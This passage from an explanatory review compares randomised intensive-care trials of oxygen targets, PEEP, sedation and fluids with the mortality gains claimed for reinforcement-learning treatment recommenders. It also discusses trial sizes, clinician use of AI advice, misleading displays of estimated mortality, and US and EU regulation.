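Audits and simulators can expose a bad policy, but randomised trials give the best evidence that a treatment choice saves lives. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups have about the same mix of mild and severe illness, including differences the records omit. Large trials have tested the treatments that learned policies adjust, and their results give a rough idea of how much patients could benefit if a policy gave more or less of a treatment.

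### Oxygen targets

In *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025) describe UK-ROX, a trial with more patients than all earlier trials of oxygen targets combined. They randomly assigned 16,500 patients on ventilators in 97 British intensive care units. One group received the lowest oxygen fraction that would keep saturation at about 90%, and doctors gave the other group oxygen as they saw fit. By 90 days, 35.4% of the lower-target group had died, compared with 34.9% under usual care. After adjustment, mortality was 0.7 percentage points higher in the lower-target group (95% confidence interval: 0.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher).

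Zheng and colleagues' policy reduced the average oxygen flow by about 6%, and their Cox model predicted a fall in mortality of 2.57 percentage points. The lower-target group in UK-ROX received 29% less supplemental oxygen, but even the favourable end of the confidence interval was a fall in mortality of only 0.7 points. If less oxygen in itself prevented deaths on the scale the Cox model predicted, the larger cut in UK-ROX should have revealed the effect.

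The comparison is inexact because UK-ROX tested a target saturation, while the policy sets a flow rate. A nurse working to a target of 90% turns the oxygen up when saturation falls and down when it rises, so one patient may need 25% oxygen and another 80%. A policy that outputs 20 litres a minute includes no instruction for adjusting the flow if saturation changes over the next ten minutes. UK-ROX therefore cannot show whether 20 litres a minute was right for a particular patient.

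The patients also differed. All of Zheng and colleagues' patients had COVID-19, but only 6.7% of those in UK-ROX had a confirmed or strongly suspected case. Martin and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect differed in patients with COVID-19, but they cite an earlier trial in which COVID-19 patients with severely low blood oxygen spent more days alive without life support on a lower oxygen target. Less oxygen may therefore have helped some of the New York patients, though the Cox model is poor evidence that it did.

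Other trials of adults mostly had results similar to those of UK-ROX. HOT-ICU found that a lower oxygenation target did not reduce 90-day deaths in acute respiratory failure, according to Healio's *Lower oxygenation target for acute hypoxemic respiratory failure does not reduce mortality* (2021). ICU-ROX, with 1,000 patients, found that conservative oxygen therapy had no significant effect on ventilator-free days, according to Healio's *Conservative oxygen therapy fails to increase ventilator-free days in mechanically ventilated patients* (2020). A 2024 meta-analysis of 13 trials with 10,632 patients, discussed in *Precision Oxygen Therapy in the Intensive Care Unit*, found a relative risk of death at 90 days of 1.01 (interval 0.95 to 1.08).

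A still larger trial, Mega-ROX, compares a lower oxygen target with a liberal approach that never lets the oxygen fraction fall below 30% during ventilation. MRINZ, the New Zealand research institute that leads it, has announced that the trial reached 40,000 patients in 137 units across 14 countries, but the announcement contains no results. The trial should be able to detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points in hospital deaths, according to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand register (ANZCTR), *The Mega Randomised Registry Trial Comparing Conservative vs. Liberal OXygenation Targets*.

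### Ventilator pressure and automatic ventilation

VentAI avoided the lowest PEEP settings, while EZ-Vent recommended low PEEP more often than clinicians did. Trials in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, give little reason to expect a large gain from raising or lowering PEEP. *Effects of higher PEEP and recruitment manoeuvres on mortality* pooled ten trials, with 3,870 patients, of higher PEEP, recruitment manoeuvres (brief high pressures meant to reopen collapsed air sacs) or both. The relative risk of death with these treatments was 0.96, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09.

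Reversing that comparison gives a relative risk of 1.04 for lower PEEP, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.19. EZ-Vent's estimated fall in mortality from 14.3% to 12.1% is a relative risk of 0.85, which is outside that interval. Its estimate in the second database, a fall from 30.6% to 29.1%, is a relative risk of 0.95, which is inside it. The trials therefore make lower PEEP an unlikely explanation for the first estimate. They do not refute the estimate itself, because EZ-Vent also changed tidal volume and oxygen, and most of its patients probably did not have this syndrome.

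The ART trial is a warning against rewarding oxygenation. Its researchers opened patients' lungs with high pressures, then set PEEP at the level where the lungs stretched most easily. *Association of different positive end-expiratory pressure selection strategies with all-cause mortality* reports that significantly more patients died by 28 days and by six months with this approach than with lower PEEP, and that more had lung damage from pressure. Among the trial's 1,010 patients, the 28-day death rate was 55.3% with this approach and 49.3% with lower PEEP.

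*Positive end-expiratory pressure titration in acute respiratory distress syndrome* suggests that ART's aggressive method, with PEEP of up to 45 centimetres of water, may have contributed to the harm. ART is therefore weak evidence against moderately higher PEEP. In the three other large trials that the review discusses, the tested strategies improved oxygenation and reduced the need for rescue treatment, so a reward based on blood oxygen would have counted them as successes even though they did not prevent deaths.

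The ACTiVE trial also found that automated ventilation improved measurements but not outcomes. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on 1,201 patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland. For half of them, a ventilator continuously adjusted its own settings in response to their measurements. For the rest, staff followed a protocol. Ventilation quality was higher in the automated group, but the median number of ventilator-free days was similar (16.7 compared with 16.3), and deaths by 28 days did not differ.

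The ACTiVE result is the closest randomised comparison for the 5.0 and 3.1 extra ventilator-free days associated with VentPilot's advice. It suggests that better-chosen settings alone may not produce gains that large. It is not a test of VentPilot, because the ACTiVE ventilator is not described as using reinforcement learning.

### Sedation in the records and in trials

Researchers have compared dexmedetomidine with other sedatives both in hospital records and in randomised trials. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between dexmedetomidine and all-cause mortality in mechanically ventilated patients*, studied patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. They matched 5,176 patients who received the drug with 5,176 who received only other sedatives, so that the groups had similar ages, severity scores and first measurements. Within 28 days, 13.4% of the dexmedetomidine group and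 19.8% of the other group died. At 180 days, a Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 0.63.

The trials found no such benefit. SPICE III assigned 4,000 ventilated patients to dexmedetomidine or usual sedation, and 29.1% of each group had died by 90 days, according to Wiki Journal Club's *SPICE III*. *Dexmedetomidine or clonidine-based sedation compared with propofol in critically ill patients*, by Walsh, Parker and colleagues, reports the A2B trial, which analysed 1,404 patients in 41 British units, about two thirds of whom had sepsis. The hazard ratio for death over 180 days with dexmedetomidine compared with propofol was 0.98, and the estimate from the records lies well outside its interval of 0.77 to 1.24.

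The use of other sedatives may explain part of the difference, but it cannot easily explain why only the records show a large benefit. Many trial patients received other sedatives. In SPICE III, 64% of the dexmedetomidine group also had propofol. But Wei and colleagues allowed other sedatives in their dexmedetomidine group too.

Timing is a more likely cause. Wei and colleagues counted patients as treated if they received dexmedetomidine at any point in intensive care, and a patient must survive until day four to receive a drug that day. Suppose the drug has no effect, and 200 of 1,000 patients die within 28 days, 80 of them in the first three days. On day four, doctors start the drug in half of the 920 survivors, chosen at random. Of the 120 later deaths, 60 occur among the 460 treated patients, or 13.0%. The untreated group includes the other 60 deaths and all 80 early ones, so 140 of its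 540 patients die, or 25.9%, about twice the treated group's rate even though the drug has no effect.

Matching patients on their first-day measurements does not remove this error. The treated patients in the study also stayed in intensive care for a median of 6.8 days, compared with 4.0 for the others, as one would expect if a longer stay gave doctors more chances to prescribe the drug. When Wei and colleagues used machine learning to confirm the drug's importance, it ranked among the best predictors of death, but an indicator that a patient lived long enough to be treated would also rank well.

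A2B is also relevant to the dexmedetomidine policy that Lee and colleagues designed to prevent delirium. Delirium rates were similar with dexmedetomidine and propofol, and agitation was about 1.5 times as common with dexmedetomidine. Better timing or dosing could still help, but the drug itself did not produce the benefit the policy is meant to increase.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In ARISE FLUIDS, a trial in septic shock, patients on restricted fluids and early vasopressors spent no more days alive and out of hospital than patients on liberal fluids, according to Thomas (2026), in *Critical Care Trials 2026*. Thomas adds that most of the year's large trials found nothing better than simpler or standard care. By contrast, all 36 reinforcement learning articles that Otten and colleagues reviewed reported that the learned policy did better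 than clinicians.

### What an average can hide

Defenders of learned policies can reply that these trials gave everyone in each arm the same strategy, whereas a policy chooses for each patient. Suppose half of all patients have a 33% risk of death on a low oxygen target and 37% under usual care, and the other half have the reverse. Mortality in a trial would be 35% in both arms, suggesting that the target makes no difference. A policy that chose correctly for every patient would lower mortality to 33%.

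The possible gain can be calculated. Let τ be the change in a patient's risk of death from switching to the low target. A perfect policy switches only the patients for whom τ is negative, so its gain over usual care for everyone is:

gain = average of max(0, −τ)

If τ averages zero over all patients, the total benefits equal the total harms, and the gain is half the average size of τ. In the example, τ is either −4 or +4 points, so the gain is 2 points. Zheng and colleagues estimated a gain of 2.57 points for their policy. If τ averages zero, the choice of target would have to change patients' risk by an average of more than 5 points, up or down, to produce that gain, and the policy would have to choose the better target for every patient.

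A trial the size of UK-ROX should detect effects that large if they followed some recorded characteristic. If its patients were split into two equal halves, the trial could measure the difference in effect between them to within about 3 points, and effects of −5 and +5 differ by 10. Martin and colleagues looked for differences by diagnosis, COVID-19 status, ethnic group and severity of illness, and found none that were statistically significant. Benefit could still depend on a combination of measurements that nobody has tested. Doctors in the usual-care group could also adjust oxygen to the patient, so a policy would have to tailor treatment better than they already do.

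Apparent differences between patient groups are often not confirmed. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a meta-analysis from February 2026, suggested that lower targets may help patients with sepsis or after cardiac arrest. The results of LOGICAL, a part of Mega-ROX with 1,840 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest, came four months later. After 180 days, 38% of patients on the lower target had survived with a good functional outcome, compared with 40% of those on liberal oxygen, according to the American College of Cardiology's *LOGICAL* (2026).

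Some results suggest that tailoring treatment could work. Thomas reports a small but significant benefit from lower oxygen targets in ventilated children, unlike the results in adults. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK 2 adjusted treatment for shock to each patient's circulation. Thomas calls it the most promising result so far for that approach, though not yet ready for practice.

#### Using old trials to test a policy

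Existing trial data could provide a fairer test of tailoring than hospital records do. A researcher would use measurements made before randomisation to calculate which oxygen target a finished policy would choose for each patient in UK-ROX. About half of the patients (some 8,200) would have been assigned that target by chance. Their death rate estimates mortality under the policy, and comparing it with the other half's death rate shows whether following the policy helps. In the example above, the two rates would be 33% and 37%.

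This form of agreement analysis avoids the usual flaw because random assignment, rather than the doctor's view of the patient, determined who received the advised treatment. Researchers must fix the policy before looking at the deaths, or it could pick up chance patterns. The method works only for choices the trial randomised. UK-ROX assigned each patient a target once, so its data could test a policy that chooses a target at the start of ventilation, but not one that sets a new flow every four hours. Testing the second kind of policy requires a trial that randomises patients repeatedly or compares the whole policy with ordinary care.

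### Testing a recommender in hospital

Developers can test a recommender in stages before letting it influence treatment. In silent running, the program calculates advice for current patients without showing it to anyone. Clinicians may then review the advice for safety, and a small feasibility study can check whether staff are able and willing to use it. Only a comparison with ordinary care, preferably randomised, can show whether patients do better with the recommender.

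Silent running would expose some of the errors described earlier. Zheng and colleagues and EZ-Vent's developers used later measurements to help fill some gaps, so their policies' advice would change as soon as the programs ran on live data. According to Nonalgorithmic, a 2026 review of offline reinforcement learning for mechanical heart support raises the same concern, that records may contain information nobody had when the decision was made. Silent running would also show how often a policy recommends a very small breath or a sudden change of dose, but it cannot show how patients would respond to the advice.

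Outside intensive care, a few researchers have gone further. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a learned policy to advise on insulin doses for 16 hospital patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The study shows that the method is workable but not that it is better than a doctor's dosing, because there was no control group and glucose often falls once patients are in hospital and staff watch it closely. Insulin is also an easier case than ventilation or sedation, because a blood test shows the effect within hours.

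No trial is known to have shown that a reinforcement learning recommender reduces deaths in intensive care. One obstacle is size. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 10.5 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

UK-ROX was designed to detect a fall in mortality from 37% to 34.5%. The sample-size formula gives about 7,700 patients per group, or 16,400 in total after allowing for an expected 6% loss to follow-up, which is close to the 16,500 enrolled. The same calculation gives the size of trial needed to test the gains claimed for learned policies.

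| Claim from records | Mortality, usual care → policy | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen policy of Zheng and colleagues | 7.9% → 5.4% at 7 days | 3,900 |
| Feeding policy of Tan and colleagues | 22.8% → 18.8% | 4,300 |
| OVISS, if matching the rule caused the difference | 40.6% → about 36% | 4,700 |
| EZ-Vent, eICU database | 14.3% → 12.1% | 9,900 |
| EZ-Vent, MIMIC-IV database | 30.6% → 29.1% | 39,000 |

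Intensive care researchers have run trials of all these sizes, although the last would have to be about as large as Mega-ROX, the largest intensive care study so far. If the real effects are half as large as claimed, each trial would need about four times as many patients. These sizes are also only enough if staff treat each patient according to the assigned group. Doctors who see the program's advice for one patient may apply it to a later patient in the control group. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but requires more patients, because people in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

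### How clinicians respond to advice

A policy can help only as far as staff follow it, and even simple instructions are hard to follow in a busy unit. Martin and colleagues checked hourly records for about 15% of the patients in UK-ROX. In the lower-target group, 42% of those patients had at least one period when staff did not follow the protocol, and these periods made up 10.6% of their time in intensive care. Of the 2,271 periods that lasted three hours or more, staff shortages or lack of awareness accounted for 857 and other clinical priorities for 413. That protocol gave staff one number to remember, whereas VentAI would have changed one patient's ventilator settings 25 times in three days.

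In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs for patients described on a computer. For some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by AI, or an AI dose with a simple explanation. The AI suggestions shifted prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation did not increase the shift. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more influenced by them than other doctors were.

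A good explanation should make doctors more likely to accept a safe dose and less likely to accept a dangerous one. In a later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, and none of the four types of explanation stood out. The group was small, and looking longer at a dose does not mean a physician will reject it.

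Even careful checking lets some errors through when there are many decisions. Suppose 1% of a policy's recommendations are dangerous and doctors catch nine out of ten of those. A patient who needs 18 decisions over three days then has nearly a 2% chance of getting at least one dangerous treatment. A hard limit on the doses the program may suggest would not depend on anyone staying alert overnight.

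Clinicians also use advice in ways that its developers did not evaluate. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians treat simulated sepsis patients using AI recommendations. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the program, but many followed only part of its advice or waited to see how the patient did, which the researchers call negotiation.

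Accepting only part of a policy's advice can be sensible, but it changes the treatment. If a policy recommends less fluid together with more vasopressor, and a doctor accepts only the first half, the patient gets a combination that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen alone. A Q-value is also calculated on the assumption that the policy makes every later decision, so it does not apply when a doctor accepts the advice at noon and ignores it at four.

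### Misreading an estimated mortality

A program could show staff these estimates as percentages. Suppose a patient is receiving 50 litres of oxygen a minute from a high-flow device, and a screen displays "estimated mortality 20%" for the current flow and "13%" for 3 litres a minute. A doctor could easily conclude that turning the oxygen down would save 7 in 100 such patients.

The pooled Cox model of Zheng and colleagues would produce almost exactly these numbers. With its coefficient of 0.01 per litre, cutting flow by 47 litres multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.47), or 0.625, which lowers predicted mortality from 20% to 13% (1 − 0.80^0.625). But flow in that model mostly reflects how badly the lungs are working, so cutting it might leave the patient short of oxygen within minutes.

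The percentage is easy to misread even with a better model. It may cover only seven days, when the family wants to know whether the patient will go home. It may also be low only because usual care works, as it was for pneumonia patients with asthma. A policy's estimated mortality is an average over many patients, and the policy's advice may harm some of them.

A less misleading display would separate the prediction from the effect of treatment. It could show that about 20% of similar patients died within seven days under their doctors' care, along with the number of similar patients who received the advised dose. If only three did, the doctor should know that before reading any percentage. An estimated benefit should have a range and be labelled as coming from records or from randomised patients. Most doctors would treat a 7-point benefit from a trial very differently from one that a Cox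 model calculated by changing a single input.

### What regulators require

In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals from monitoring equipment, so a neural network that reads a continuous stream of monitor data and outputs a dose would probably count as a device. The Food and Drug Administration can clear some devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so clearance does not prove that a product saves lives.

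The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm a wrong decision could cause. The software belongs in the highest class, III, if the decisions could lead to death or irreversible harm, as many dosing decisions in intensive care could. An independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must normally supply evidence from a clinical investigation, and a favourable score on past patients' records would rarely be enough.
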